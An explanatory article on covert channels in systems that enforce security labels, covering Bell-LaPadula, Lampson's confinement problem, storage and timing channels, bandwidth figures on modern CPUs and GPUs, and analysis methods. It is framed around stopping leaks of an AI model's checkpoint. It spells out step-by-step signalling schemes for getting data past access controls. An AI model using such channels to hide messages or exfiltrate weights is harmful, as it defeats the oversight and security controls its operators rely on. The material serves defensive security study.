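# Covert channels and bandwidth limits in systems that enforce security labels

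## Security labels and the leaks they do not stop

A covert channel lets one program pass information to another, in violation of the security policy of the computer they share, through something not meant to carry data, such as how full a disk is or how long a request takes. Researchers have studied these channels since the early 1970s, mostly for military and intelligence computers that hold both secret and unclassified files. A company that has trained a large AI model faces the same problem if it keeps the checkpoint (the saved file of the model's weights, hundreds of gigabytes or more) on machines where many people run programs. An attacker who cannot copy the file might still get a program to leak its contents through a covert channel, a few bits at a time. The seriousness of this threat depends on how fast the channel can carry data and how much data there is to send.

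### Labels and the two rules

A covert channel gets round a rule, and the rule is usually one about labels. A label is a mark of sensitivity that the system attaches to each file and each running program, and that users cannot change at will. In the military scheme a label has two parts: a level from a ranked list, such as confidential, secret and top secret, and a set of compartments, which sort information by subject. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. With a label written as a pair of level L and compartments C:

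(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) when L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

The label "top secret, submarines" dominates "secret, submarines". Neither "secret, submarines" nor "secret, satellites" dominates the other, so information may not pass between them in either direction.

Suppose the company labels its checkpoint "weights" and everything else, from test questions to office mail, "general", with "weights" as the higher label. A researcher starts a job labelled "weights" to evaluate the model. The job may read both the checkpoint and the test questions, but it may write only to places labelled "weights". Even a single test score stays there until a trusted program or person releases it.

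Those permissions follow from two rules in the Bell-LaPadula model, which David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at the MITRE Corporation in the early 1970s. A program may read an object only if the program's label dominates the object's (no reading up). It may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the program's (no writing down). The ban on writing down is called the *-property, pronounced "star property". As stated, it permits writing up, and *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) lets a program append to a file above its own level. Ordinary write access includes reading, so it requires the two labels to be equal. Nothing in the example is above "weights", so the job can write only at its own label.

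The ban on writing down is less obvious than the ban on reading up, because it stops a program with high access from producing even a harmless low file. Bell argues that a program with a sensitive file open for reading and a less sensitive one open for writing might copy the contents of the first into the second. The label on the second file would then be false, and a system that decides everything by labels could no longer control access to the copied contents. The system must therefore refuse this combination of accesses, whether or not the program would have copied anything.

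Bell softened this in two ways. A subject (in practice, a program running for a user) can work at a current level below the user's clearance, so the researcher can still write general memos from a session that cannot read the checkpoint. The model also exempts trusted subjects from the *-property, provided someone has shown that they will not mix information of different levels. A program that releases test scores would need that exemption, and would then belong to the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware and software that must work correctly for the labels to be enforced.

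### What the rules protect against

Bell considered honest mistakes as well as attacks, because a bug can put secret data in the wrong file. Among attacks, the Trojan horse best explains the ban on writing down. It is a program that does its stated job while also working for an attacker, with the access rights of whoever runs it.

Jordan (1987), in *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems*, gives an example with two users, Doe and Drake. Doe owns a sensitive file and has set its access list so that only he can read it. Drake writes a useful utility and hides in it a function that copies Doe's file into one of Drake's own. The access list on Drake's file lets Doe's programs write to it and Drake's programs read it. Drake tells Doe how efficient the utility is, and Doe runs it. The utility works perfectly, and the hidden function gives Drake the data without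 any program exceeding its permissions.

Jordan then runs the same attack on a system with labels. Doe and his file are labeled "sensitive", and Drake and his file are labeled "non-sensitive". The utility takes on Doe's label when Doe starts it, so it can read the sensitive file but cannot write to Drake's. In the running example, the researcher might install an evaluation library with a hidden copying function. The function can read the checkpoint, but it can write only to places labeled "weights", which the attacker's general account cannot read. The attacker need not have written the library. Nita-Rotaru points out in *Access control* that software with an exploitable bug also carries out the attacker's intentions with the privileges of the user who started it.

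The access lists in Jordan's story are a form of discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who may use it. Labels belong to mandatory access control, in which the system enforces its rules regardless of what the owner wants. In his lecture slides, Ravi Sandhu gives the drawback of discretionary access control as "Does not protect copies".

### Lampson's confinement problem

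Labels stop a program from writing data where an attacker can read it, but not from doing other things the attacker can notice. Lampson (1973) first described this in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, starting from the commercial worry of a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program owned by someone else. A service that does its job badly at least leaves the customer with the wrong output as evidence, but there will generally be no sign if it leaks the data to its owner. The confinement problem is to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller.

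Lampson listed seven possible leaks, numbered from zero. Each appears below with the class he put it in and how the label rules would affect it if the service ran at a high label and its owner at a low one.

| Leak | Lampson's class | Do labels stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0. The service remembers the data and returns it when its owner calls | Storage | Yes, if its memory keeps the high label |
| 1. It writes to a permanent file in its owner's directory | Storage | Yes |
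| 2. It writes to a temporary file, which the owner reads before it disappears | Storage | Yes for the contents, not always for the file's existence |
| 3. It sends a message to its owner's program | Storage | Yes |
| 4. It encodes data in the bill for its services | Legitimate | Not if the owner must get a copy of the bill |
| 5. It opens and closes files that its owner also tries to open | Storage | No |
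| 6. It varies its use of the processor, disk or memory, and so the speed of the machine | Covert | No |

Leaks 5 and 6, which Lampson credited to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, are the ones that matter here. In leak 5, the high program opens a low file for reading, and the owner's program tries to write to the same file. The label rules allow both actions. But many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it, so the owner learns whether the high program has the file open. This conveys one bit, and the two programs can repeat the process to send more.

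Lampson defined three classes of channel. Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the service can alter and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. He used "covert" only for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine. Denning (1976) still used the terms this way, and set covert channels aside to deal with the other two kinds.

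Usage has since shifted. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, reports that people now count both storage and timing channels as covert, and treat the abuse of legitimate output as a separate subject, information hiding. In the current sense:

- A storage channel is a covert channel in which the sender changes some shared state and the receiver reads it, directly or indirectly.
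- A timing channel is a covert channel in which the sender changes how long something takes and the receiver measures the time.

Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, says that in theory there is no fundamental distinction between storage and timing channels, and keeps the two names only to match the US government's evaluation criteria.

Enforcing the labels carefully does not eliminate covert channels. Millen learned this at MITRE, in a meeting with the team building a secure operating-system kernel. He had just proved mathematically that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model. The kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, was explaining how a program with a high label could signal to one with a low label by using up the disk quota. Both men were right, because a model of access control covers who may read and write which objects, but not what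 a low program can infer when its request for disk space fails.

### Why the idea needs a mandatory policy

Looking for covert channels makes little sense in a system that has only owner-controlled permissions. Gligor argues that such a system cannot determine whether a program acting for a user is releasing that user's data legitimately, so a Trojan horse can send the data out through ordinary files and messages. Drake, for example, did not need to use the disk quota. If the evaluation job in the running example could open a network connection to any destination, estimating the covert channels on that machine would not help the company assess its risk.

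Whether a path counts as covert also depends on what the policy forbids. Gligor compares a policy that bans all communication between two programs with a multilevel policy that lets information flow upward. A signal from the low program to the high one violates the first policy but may be legal under the second. Under a multilevel policy with "weights" above "general", only signals from the "weights" side to the "general" side are leaks.

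### Who the attackers are, and who is left out

The threat consists of two cooperating programs. The sender runs at a high security level, usually as a Trojan horse inside something that an authorised user chose to run, while the receiver runs at a low one, under an account that the attacker controls. According to Millen, the sender must find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period while the receiver runs alongside it, and neither may set off an alarm in the audit records. For years nobody would say in public whether anyone had tried this outside a laboratory, but Millen recalls that Bob Morris finally answered "Yes" at a workshop.

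Gligor's guide excludes from this threat model any channels that only administrators or operators could exploit through their privileged software, because the organisation has to trust these people anyway and they usually have more effective ways to disclose the data. For example, an administrator who can remove a disk has no need to signal through the disk quota. Administrators can still leak data, so the organisation needs other safeguards against them.

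The same reasoning excludes a cleared user who decides to talk. In a 1990 conference poster that the website Multicians reproduces, T. H. Van Vleck wrote that a spy "can always memorize a secret and type it into an unclassified file", and that the ban on writing data down to a lower level exists to protect users from Trojan horses. His point depends on the secret being short. Nobody can memorise a terabyte, so a cleared insider who wants a whole checkpoint and lacks an administrator's powers may have good reason to write the sending program personally. Van Vleck conceded that a site cannot prevent this unless it forbids all programming at the high level.

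### Why the rate became the measure

Around 1976 Van Vleck told Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, that timing channels were too slow, noisy and easily clogged to matter. A few days later Mullen showed him two programs on a large shared machine at MIT. Text typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later, at about the speed of a teletype and with an occasional wrong letter. The only link between the programs was the time that certain reads from memory or disk took.

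Mullen pointed out that noise does not stop a covert channel, and Lampson had already explained why. Codes from information theory can get a message through as long as the sender has any effect on the machine, however small. Any working channel will therefore leak the whole secret eventually, and channels differ in how long this takes.

Designers could in principle aim for zero leakage. Lampson's simplest rule, that a confined program may call no other program, would suffice, but he called it "quite impractical", since even a request to the operating system can leak information. He also doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Steven Lipner judged in 1975 that closing the channels Lampson called covert would reduce performance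 unreasonably, and might be impossible where programs share physical resources. In his later guide, Gligor likewise wrote that as long as programs share processors, buses and memory, some channels will appear however designers specify the TCB.

The remaining option was to limit each channel's capacity, which Lampson had offered as a less demanding course for customers who could accept some leakage. Capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry information with negligible error. Designers can work to reduce it and evaluators can use it to compare channels, and the US Defense Department's criteria of 1983, known as the Orange Book, gave figures for it. Millen cautions that a channel's rate determines its seriousness only "in part". The standards call this rate "bandwidth", which Gligor admits is an abuse of terminology, because engineers measure the bandwidth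 of an analog signal in hertz.

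## How storage channels and timing channels carry a message

A covert channel needs something that a high program can change and a low program can detect. In many storage channels, the low program detects the change through an ordinary error message. One of the clearest examples involves deleting a directory.

### The upgraded directory

High files need a place in a directory tree whose top is low. Systems that combine UNIX with labels therefore let a low process (a running program) create an upgraded directory, which has a higher label than the directory that contains it. In the running example, a researcher working at "general" might create a directory labelled "weights" to hold evaluation results. The researcher's "general" processes cannot see its contents, but they can still delete it, because deletion changes only the low directory above it. A high process cannot delete it, because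 changing that low directory would be writing down.

UNIX also refuses to delete a directory that still has files in it, and Gligor shows how this refusal becomes a channel:

1. The low process creates an upgraded directory.
2. To send a 1, the high process puts a file in the directory. To send a 0, it makes sure that the directory is empty.
3. The low process tries to delete the directory. It records a 1 if the attempt fails and a 0 if it succeeds.
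4. After a success, the low process creates the directory again. The two processes then repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next bit.

Both processes obey the label rules. The high process writes only in a high directory, and the low process writes only in a low directory and never reads a high file. The low process gets the information from whether a request it is allowed to make succeeds or fails. Multics, the time-sharing system that Honeywell sold, let users delete a directory together with everything under it, so it did not have this channel. Gligor thinks changing UNIX to work this way is undesirable, because existing programs may depend on the deletion being refused.

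Gligor puts the channel's capacity at only 0.512 bits per second on Secure Xenix, a version of UNIX with labels, running on an IBM PS/2 Model 80 desktop computer. The deletion calls take up most of the transmission time. One successful and one failed deletion together took 3.2 seconds.

### Full tables and running counters

The same computer had another storage channel about ninety times as fast, with a capacity of 47.63 bits per second. UNIX lists the files in use in the inode table, which has a fixed number of entries. When only one entry is free, the high process can send a 1 by opening a file, which takes the entry, or a 0 by leaving the entry free. The low process then tries to open a file, which fails if the bit is 1 and succeeds if it is 0. After a success, the low process closes its file to free the entry for the next bit.

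In what Gligor calls a resource-exhaustion channel, the sender either uses up a limited resource or leaves some available, and the receiver requests some to find out which. The disk quota that alarmed Millen at MITRE worked the same way.

In an event-count channel, the sender changes a count without exhausting a resource. The usual example is the process identifier, the number that the system gives to each new process. Many systems add one each time. A low process can start two processes, one after the other, and compare their numbers. The numbers will be consecutive unless another process started in between, so a high program can send a 1 by starting one. Gligor gives a rate of 10 to 500 bits per second for this channel on most systems. The transfer causes no errors, whereas a resource-exhaustion channel produces a stream of "table full" errors that are rare in normal use.

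### Labels that change while the system runs

In these examples the labels stay fixed, and the message travels through something that has no label, such as a count of free entries. A label can also carry a message if programs can cause it to change.

A technical bulletin on Multics describes a rule for communication lines. While a process is using a line, the system marks the line with that process's label and refuses it to any process with a lower label. This protects the data on the line. But a low process can request the line repeatedly, and each request succeeds or fails depending on whether a high process is using the line. The high process can therefore send one bit after another by taking and releasing the line.

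The leak can be much larger if the system relabels files. Suppose the company's file system allowed a "weights" job to write to a "general" file and then raised the file's label to "weights", instead of forbidding the write. Every file containing sensitive data would end up with the right label, but an attacker could still use the relabelling to extract a secret. The attacker first creates a hundred empty "general" files, numbered in order. A Trojan horse in the evaluation job then writes a single character to each file whose number corresponds to a 1 in the secret. When the attacker tries to open all hundred files, the system correctly refuses access to the relabelled ones, and the pattern of refusals reveals a hundred bits of the secret. Hiding the relabelled files would not help, because the attacker knows which files should be there.

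Fixing each file's label at creation, before any program can write secrets to the file, removes this channel. It does not remove channels that use devices programs take turns using. Gligor describes a printer that a high process attaches or detaches while a low process tries to attach it. When the printer is busy, the low process gets a refusal whatever the printer's label, and learns just as much from it.

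### Taking turns on a processor

Timing channels require only a delay that the receiver can detect, not a refusal or an error. The two standard examples rely on how an operating system shares one processor among several processes. The system gives each process a turn of limited length, called a quantum, typically between 50 and 1,000 milliseconds. A process may stop early if it has nothing to do. Gligor takes both examples from a 1978 thesis by J. C. Huskamp.

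In the quantum-time channel, the sender uses a short part of its quantum to send a 0 and a long part to send a 1. The receiver measures how long it waits for its own turn. The sender must be able to stop before its quantum ends and be ready again when the next one begins. It can do this by setting an alarm and going to sleep, or by causing a page fault, a request for data that the system has to fetch from disk. A quantum of 100 to 200 milliseconds leaves enough time for either.

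In the interquantum-time channel, the sender signals through the time between its turns on the processor. The two programs agree beforehand on a series of moments, one for each bit. At each moment the sender runs if the bit is 1 and blocks itself if the bit is 0. Only one process can run at a time, so the receiver can read each bit from whether it got the processor at that moment.

Both programs need only permission to run. UC Davis' *Communication Between Virtual Machines Using the CPU* (1999), an entry in a vulnerability database, traces the first known report of such signalling to Marvin Schaefer and colleagues in 1977. They were studying KVM/370, an IBM system that divided one mainframe into several virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer. The only remedy the entry gives is to share no resources among the virtual machines, which removes much of the reason for running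 them on one mainframe.

These channels are slow because the sender and receiver must wait for their turns to run. A channel that sends one bit per 100-millisecond quantum cannot exceed 10 bits per second. On a machine with several processors, the sender and receiver can run at the same time, but they still compete for the path to memory. The sender makes many memory accesses at an agreed moment to send a 1 and none to send a 0, while the receiver times a fixed set of its own accesses. Gligor notes that giving each processor a private cache reduces the competition but does not end it, because both programs can fill their caches and go back to using main memory. Millen calls channels of this type "nearly unavoidable" and puts their bandwidth at thousands of bits per second.

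### The disk arm and the two clocks

A covert channel that used the arm of a disk drive made people doubt that storage and timing channels were really different. The disk stores data on numbered rings called cylinders, and the arm moves across them to read and write. To reduce movement, many systems use the elevator algorithm, which keeps the arm going in one direction until no requests remain ahead of it, then reverses it.

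In Gligor's version of the channel, the low process owns cylinders 51 to 59, and the high process may read them because the label rules allow reading down. The low process first requests cylinder 55, which brings the arm there. The high process then requests cylinder 53 to send a 0 or cylinder 57 to send a 1. Next, the low process requests cylinders 52 and 58 together. The arm continues in the direction it was moving, so it reaches 52 first after a 0 and 58 first after a 1. The low process reads the bit from the order in which its two requests finish.

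The receiver has not measured any time, so by the usual definition this is a storage channel, with the position and direction of the disk arm as the stored state. But the UC Davis lecture slides *Covert Channels* point out that the receiver could instead time how long each request takes. The usual definition would then make it a timing channel, even though the sender's actions and the arm's movement would be exactly the same.

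Specialists disagreed on whether the disk-arm channel was a storage channel or a timing channel. Gligor's guide lists it as a timing channel, but the guide's references include a 1991 paper by Paul Karger and John Wray called *Storage Channels in Disk Arm Optimization*. Millen credits the channel to Schaefer and says Wray described it as "a timing channel with a storage exploitation", or possibly the other way round.

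Wray (1992) concluded that the division into two types was flawed, because some channels have features of both, and proposed a model of timing channels that allows for this. In that model, as *The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) summarizes it, a timing channel exists when the receiver has access to two clocks and the sender controls their relative rates. A clock here means any series of events, such as the time of day or the receiver's own progress through its instructions, which every program can observe. In the disk-arm channel, the completions of the requests for cylinders 52 and 58 are events on two different clocks, and the sender controls which comes first. On this account the receiver was comparing those two clocks, so taking away its access to the time of day would not have stopped the channel.

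Whether a covert channel is a storage channel or a timing channel depends on how someone uses it, and one channel can be both. In *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code*, He and Gligor (1992) came to a compatible view from studying programs. Suppose a high process fills the disk and a low process then asks for space. The low process may get an error message, or the request may take a different length of time. The full disk is a storage channel if the receiver uses the error and a timing channel if it uses the delay.

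They also showed that a timing channel requires less than Richard Kemmerer's earlier list of conditions had suggested. The receiver needs a time reference, but the sender does not, and the two need not use the same resource. In one of their examples, the sender uses up a resource that the processes ahead of the receiver in the queue need. This changes how long those processes run, and the receiver notices that its turn comes earlier or later. An analyst who looked only for resources that both programs use would miss this channel.

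Gligor suggests also distinguishing the two types by how long the signal lasts. A timing signal is lost unless the receiver detects it immediately, while a storage signal, such as a full disk, remains. This distinction works for the processor-scheduling channels but not for much of today's hardware. *SpecBox* (2021) divides timing channels into persistent and volatile ones. A processor cache is persistent because the data the sender left in it stays there for a while, although the receiver must still time an access to detect it. Competition for a memory bus is volatile, so the receiver has to measure it while the sender is competing.

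People still distinguish storage channels from timing channels partly because storage channels are easier to rule out. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) observes that small variations in execution time are harder to reason about or prevent than changes in stored values. Researchers had already proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had no storage channels, but Cock and colleagues had to collect 2,000 hours of measurements to study its timing channels.

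### Getting a long message through

Sending one bit is fairly simple. To send a long message, the two programs must also stay synchronized, handle interference from other programs on the machine, and avoid wasting time between bits.

To keep in step, the receiver needs a signal that a new bit is ready, and the sender needs a signal that it may replace the old one. UC Davis' slides illustrate this with two processes that share a file system. The sender creates a file named "0" or "1", and then a second file named "send". When "send" appears, the receiver checks whether "0" or "1" exists, then deletes that file and "send". When "send" disappears, the sender can go on to the next bit.

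Label rules let a low program send information to a high one, so the receiver can acknowledge each bit with an ordinary message. In this exchange of signals, only the sender's notice that a bit is ready has to travel covertly. Gligor reports that Schaefer introduced the name "quasi-synchronous" for such channels in 1974. The programs can also mix markers into the message, which slows transmission, or follow a clock that both can see.

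The receiver also needs a rule for which reading means 1. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), the sender begins with a short known sequence, which the receiver uses to determine whether a longer delay means 1 or 0. In the first transmission, before this calibration, the receiver got about 48% of the bits wrong, which is no better than guessing.

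Noise comes mainly from other programs. The upgraded directory channel has none, because the two processes can use a directory that nobody else touches, so every bit arrives correctly. In a channel through the process identifiers, anybody who starts a program at the wrong moment turns a 0 into a 1. Other processes also slow a channel by taking up time. Gligor cites an analysis in which they reduced typical channels' rates by up to about 75%.

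Errors need not affect 0s and 1s equally. In the interquantum-time channel, if the sender runs, the receiver never gets the processor, so a 1 always arrives as a 1. If the sender stays idle to send a 0, a third program may run instead, and the receiver wrongly records a 1. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang study channels in which only one symbol is noisy in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, and give a processor scheduler as an example.

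The simplest code for overcoming noise is repetition. *Shield Bash* (2025) sent each bit 16 times through the cache of an Intel Xeon processor and still achieved 6 kilobytes per second with 0.3% errors, although a software delay simulated part of the timing. The label rules also allow a receiver that detects a damaged block to ask the high program to send it again.

Sending faster causes more errors. The cross-GPU channel had 0.5% errors at 50 bits per second and about 9% at 100. The faster setting is still slightly better for a patient attacker, because error-correcting codes could deliver about 56 reliable bits per second if the errors are random. Using more than two symbols similarly carries more data per symbol but causes more errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines a channel based on the delays that a protective mechanism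 in memory chips adds when programs use the same row too often. With three symbols, this channel had 4% errors and a capacity of 46.7 kilobits per second. Adding a fourth raised the errors to 29% and cut the capacity to 10.1 kilobits per second. The two-symbol version's capacity stayed above 20.9 kilobits per second until the noise reached 88% on the paper's scale.

The remaining waste comes from switching between the programs. On the PS/2 each switch took about 3 milliseconds, and each bit needed at least two switches. A channel that sent one bit per exchange was therefore limited to about 167 bits per second, even if everything else took no time. Attackers can avoid this limit by aggregation, which means using several covert channels together. With eight upgraded directories, for example, the sender can set all eight before the receiver looks at any, so eight bits need only two switches.

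Gligor calls this serial aggregation. In parallel aggregation, several pairs of programs run at once on different processors, and their rates add up:

R(total) = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

The attacker reaches this maximum only if the system runs all the pairs at the same time and the pairs can coordinate quickly with each other. Otherwise, the total drops to what serial aggregation would give. On a machine with many processors, an attacker may therefore achieve a much higher bandwidth than that of the fastest single channel.

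### Rates on current hardware

Some old channels have similar modern versions. Van Vleck (1990), in *Timing Channels*, writes that the delays in Mullen's demonstration came from page faults. *Exploiting Page Faults for Covert Communication* (2025) also uses page faults, on an AMD Ryzen 7 processor running Linux. Solid-state drives have no arm, but Juffinger, Rauscher and colleagues, in *Secret Spilling Drive*, found that they also have timing channels, which appear when programs request more operations than the drive can perform.

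The fastest channels now run through the processor. A cache is a small memory that holds copies of recently used data, and reading from it takes much less time than reading from main memory. *RogueRFM* (2025) describes two ways to signal through a cache. In Flush+Reload, the sender and receiver can both reach the same memory address. The sender either brings the contents of that address into the cache or removes them, and the receiver times a read of the address. Prime+Probe doesn't need a shared address. The receiver fills part of the cache with its own data, then later times reads of that data to learn whether the sender has displaced any of it.

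A system with labels may well allow the first of these, for the same reason it allows the disk-arm channel. A high program may read low files, so a high program and a low program can have the same low file or software library in memory.

Variants of these methods continue to appear. *Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation* (2025) uses an instruction, added to recent Intel processors, that moves data between cache levels. The sender and receiver agree on one cache line, the small block in which a cache stores data. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) considers a last-level cache (the one a processor's cores share) that compresses several lines together to save space. The receiver can tell from the delay whether the cache had to decompress the data. *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026)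 uses a processor's front end, the part that fetches and decodes instructions.

GPUs, the chips on which large models run, also have covert channels. *NVBleed* (2025) studies NVLink, the connection through which Nvidia's GPUs exchange data. In its faster design, the sender puts traffic on the link and the receiver measures the resulting delay. In another, the receiver reads the counters that record traffic on the link, much as a process on an older system might read identifiers. This design reached 1.39 kilobits per second with an error rate of 8.8% on an Nvidia DGX-1 server. The sender and receiver ran in the same virtual machine, so the results do not directly apply to a company that gives each label its own virtual machine. The cross-GPU channel of 2026 runs between separate GPUs through the server's main memory.

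The table sets the measured rates beside that of the inode table on the PS/2.

| Source | Hardware | What the two programs share | Rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* | Intel processor | The processor's front end | 16.14 Mbit/s | 4.54% |
| *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* | Compressed last-level cache | The cache | 2.89 Mbit/s | 0.98% |
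| *Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation* | Intel processor | An agreed cache line | 2.85 Mbit/s | 0.018% |
| *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* | The same cache, using Prime+Probe | The cache | 220 kbit/s | 0.91% |
| *NVBleed* | GPUs on Google Cloud | NVLink and a virtual machine | 70.6 kbit/s | 4.78% |
| *NVBleed* | GPUs in a DGX-1 server | NVLink and a virtual machine | 60.7 kbit/s | 1.86% |
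| Cock and colleagues | ARM processor (Exynos4412) running seL4 | One core, in turns, and its caches, but no memory | 2,400 bit/s | Allowed for in the rate |
| Gligor | IBM PS/2 Model 80 running Secure Xenix | The operating system's inode table | 47.6 bit/s | None assumed |
| *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* | Two-socket server | Main memory, with separate GPUs | 20 to 50 bit/s | 0 to 2% |

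The front-end channel is over 300,000 times as fast as the inode table channel. For each bit, the inode table channel needed two process switches and several system calls, which took up to 12 milliseconds each. The front-end channel sends five bits in about 1,239 processor cycles, or 0.31 microseconds, without any system calls. Enforcing labels would not slow it down, because labels do not affect how a processor decodes instructions.

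Newer hardware does not always leak more. The channel between GPUs on a 2026 server is about as fast as the inode table channel on a 1980s desktop computer. The rates in the table generally fall as the two programs share less. The company might face a leak of millions of bits per second if it ran "general" jobs on the same processor as its evaluation job, but tens of bits per second if the jobs shared only a server's main memory.

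Comparisons between papers are rough, since each team used its own machines and methods. Cock and colleagues provide firmer evidence because they compared different ways of sharing the same chip. When they divided the larger cache between the two programs and emptied the smaller ones at every switch, the rate fell from 2,400 bits per second to 25. The signalling method also affects the rate. On the same compressed cache, timing the decompression was 13 times as fast as Prime+Probe. It also caused 0.38 cache misses per bit, compared with 52.8 for Prime+Probe, so a defender watching for unusual numbers of misses would have far less to detect.

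These rates come from laboratory tests of cooperating programs, often at the best of many settings and with short messages. The cross-GPU test sent 200 or 512 bits at a time, and the compressed-cache test sent 5,000. *Shield Bash* counted its errors over 196,608 transmitted bits, or 24 kilobytes including repetition. A one-terabyte checkpoint is about 40 million times as long. Errors in some channels increase as the message grows. In the page-fault channel, this happens because the sender eventually runs out of fresh pages and has to reuse ones that the system has kept in memory. Enlarging the shared memory from 16 to 32 megabytes reduced the errors from 4% to 1%, but the message was only 100 bits long.

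## How analysts search a system for covert channels

An operating system keeps many internal records that have no labels, such as the number of free entries in the inode table. Gligor describes a covert channel as a variable inside the TCB, an operation that lets a high process alter it, and an operation that lets a low process observe it. In the inode table channel, the variable is the number of free entries, and opening a file serves as both operations.

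The analyst has to find every such combination. In UNIX, about ten to forty operations can alter or observe a typical covert channel variable.

Analysts can work from a system's reference manuals, formal specification or source code. Reference manuals always exist, but they leave out most of what happens inside the TCB and may appear too late to change the design. A formal specification, which defines precisely what each operation does, comes earlier, but the finished code usually includes functions that the specification does not cover. On SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, these included performance monitoring, auditing and debugging. The source code contains every channel that comes from software, but takes the most work to analyse.

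### Tracing information through statements

Syntactic information-flow analysis treats each statement in a specification or program as a movement of information. The statement "a := b" moves information from b to a. A conditional statement can move information from a variable without copying it:

if v = k then w := b else w := c

Here information also flows from v to w, because someone who can tell whether w received b or c knows whether v equaled k.

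The analyst gives every variable a label, and a tool turns each flow into a formula that must be true for the flow to be legal. For "a := b", the label of a must dominate the label of b. A theorem prover then tries to prove the formulas for each path through the TCB. Any formula it cannot prove points to a possible covert channel.

In principle this method misses no illegal flow in the text under analysis, but it raises many false alarms. On SCOMP, 68 formulas remained unproved, and Gligor reports that only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false.

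False alarms arise because many variables inside a TCB have no fixed label. Gligor gives an example based on the Secure Xenix operation that opens a message queue. The operation writes to a variable and then returns a value that depends on it. Processes at every level use the operation, so no single label suits the variable, and the tool cannot prove that the flow is legal. No illegal flow can occur, because the code checks the caller's access rights before the write and again before the return, but a purely syntactic tool ignores those checks.

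In a later method, analysts first identify which operations alter each variable and which observe it, and apply the label rules only once they know the labels at both ends. Applying the method to Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years, and He and Gligor later automated much of the work. The syntactic tools saw little use. They analysed formal specifications, which according to Millen "no real programmer liked to write".

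### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, proposed a method that needs no labels on internal variables and works on anything from an English description to source code. The analyst draws a table with a row for each attribute that processes share and a column for each operation, then writes R in a cell if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it.

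Kemmerer demonstrates the method on a small file system. A process must open a file before reading it and lock it before writing to it. It cannot lock a file that any process has open for reading. If an operation's conditions do not hold, the operation simply has no effect. Three of the system's eight operations and three of its attributes are enough to show the method:

| Attribute of the file | Open_File | Lock_File | File_Locked |
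|---|---|---|---|
| Which processes have it open for reading | R, M | R | R (added) |
| Whether it is locked | R | R, M | R |
| Its security classes | R | R | R |

Most entries come directly from the description. Lock_File, for example, checks that no process has the file open and then marks it as locked. File_Locked only reports whether the file is locked, so its top cell is empty at first.

Next, the analyst adds indirect flows. File_Locked reads the lock mark, which Lock_File sets, and whether Lock_File succeeds depends on who has the file open. The answer from File_Locked can therefore reveal whether a process has the file open, so the analyst adds an R to the top cell. In general, if one operation reads an attribute that a second operation modifies, the analyst records the first as also reading everything the second reads. The analyst repeats this step until it adds no new entries, which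 gives the transitive closure of the matrix.

Only a row with both an R and an M can contain a channel. No operation modifies the security classes, so the bottom row cannot carry a message. The middle row carries only legal messages if processes may write only at their own label, as in the running example. Locking a file requires write permission, so only a process at the file's label can lock it, and only processes at that label or above can detect the lock.

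The top row does contain a covert channel. Suppose a "weights" process and a "general" process agree on a "general" file:

1. To send a 1, the "weights" process opens the file for reading, which the label rules allow. To send a 0, it leaves the file closed.
2. The "general" process calls Lock_File, which has no effect if the file is open.
3. The "general" process calls File_Locked. It records a 1 if the file is not locked and a 0 if it is.
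4. The processes close or unlock the file and start again.

This is leak 5 on Lampson's list. Without the added R, an analyst might have dismissed it, because Lock_File does not return a success or failure status to its caller.

Kemmerer says the method increases confidence that the analyst has found every channel but does not guarantee it. The matrix's accuracy depends on the system description used to build it. Gligor compared a matrix built from the Xenix manuals with an automated analysis of Secure Xenix's source code for three file-system variables. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

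The method also assumes a single processor with only one process active at a time. This excludes cases where two programs on separate processors compete for memory, and some of the fastest channels work this way. Kemmerer intended the matrix for timing channels as well, but according to Gligor's guide, it is no more effective for them than examining each system call ad hoc.

### Potential and real channels

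A flow tool or a matrix produces a list of potential channels. A potential channel is real only if two processes can use some sequence of operations to send a message through it. Analysts have to look for that sequence by hand, which Kemmerer says takes "imagination and insight".

Gligor illustrates the difference with the file table in Secure Xenix, which has an entry for each open file. The operations "creat" and "open" both take an entry and fail if the table is full, so the sender and the receiver can each use either one, as in the inode table channel. The operation "fork", which starts a new process, also modifies the table by increasing the count of processes using an existing entry. But it does not take a new entry, so a high process cannot use it to fill the table. A matrix that records only that "fork" modifies the file table would list a channel that nobody can use.

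Which variable a call changes can also depend on the circumstances. If a file does not exist, "creat" makes one and reduces the number of free inodes. If the file already exists, "creat" empties it, which increases the number of free disk blocks but leaves the number of free inodes unchanged. A process can thus use the same call to send a signal through either variable.

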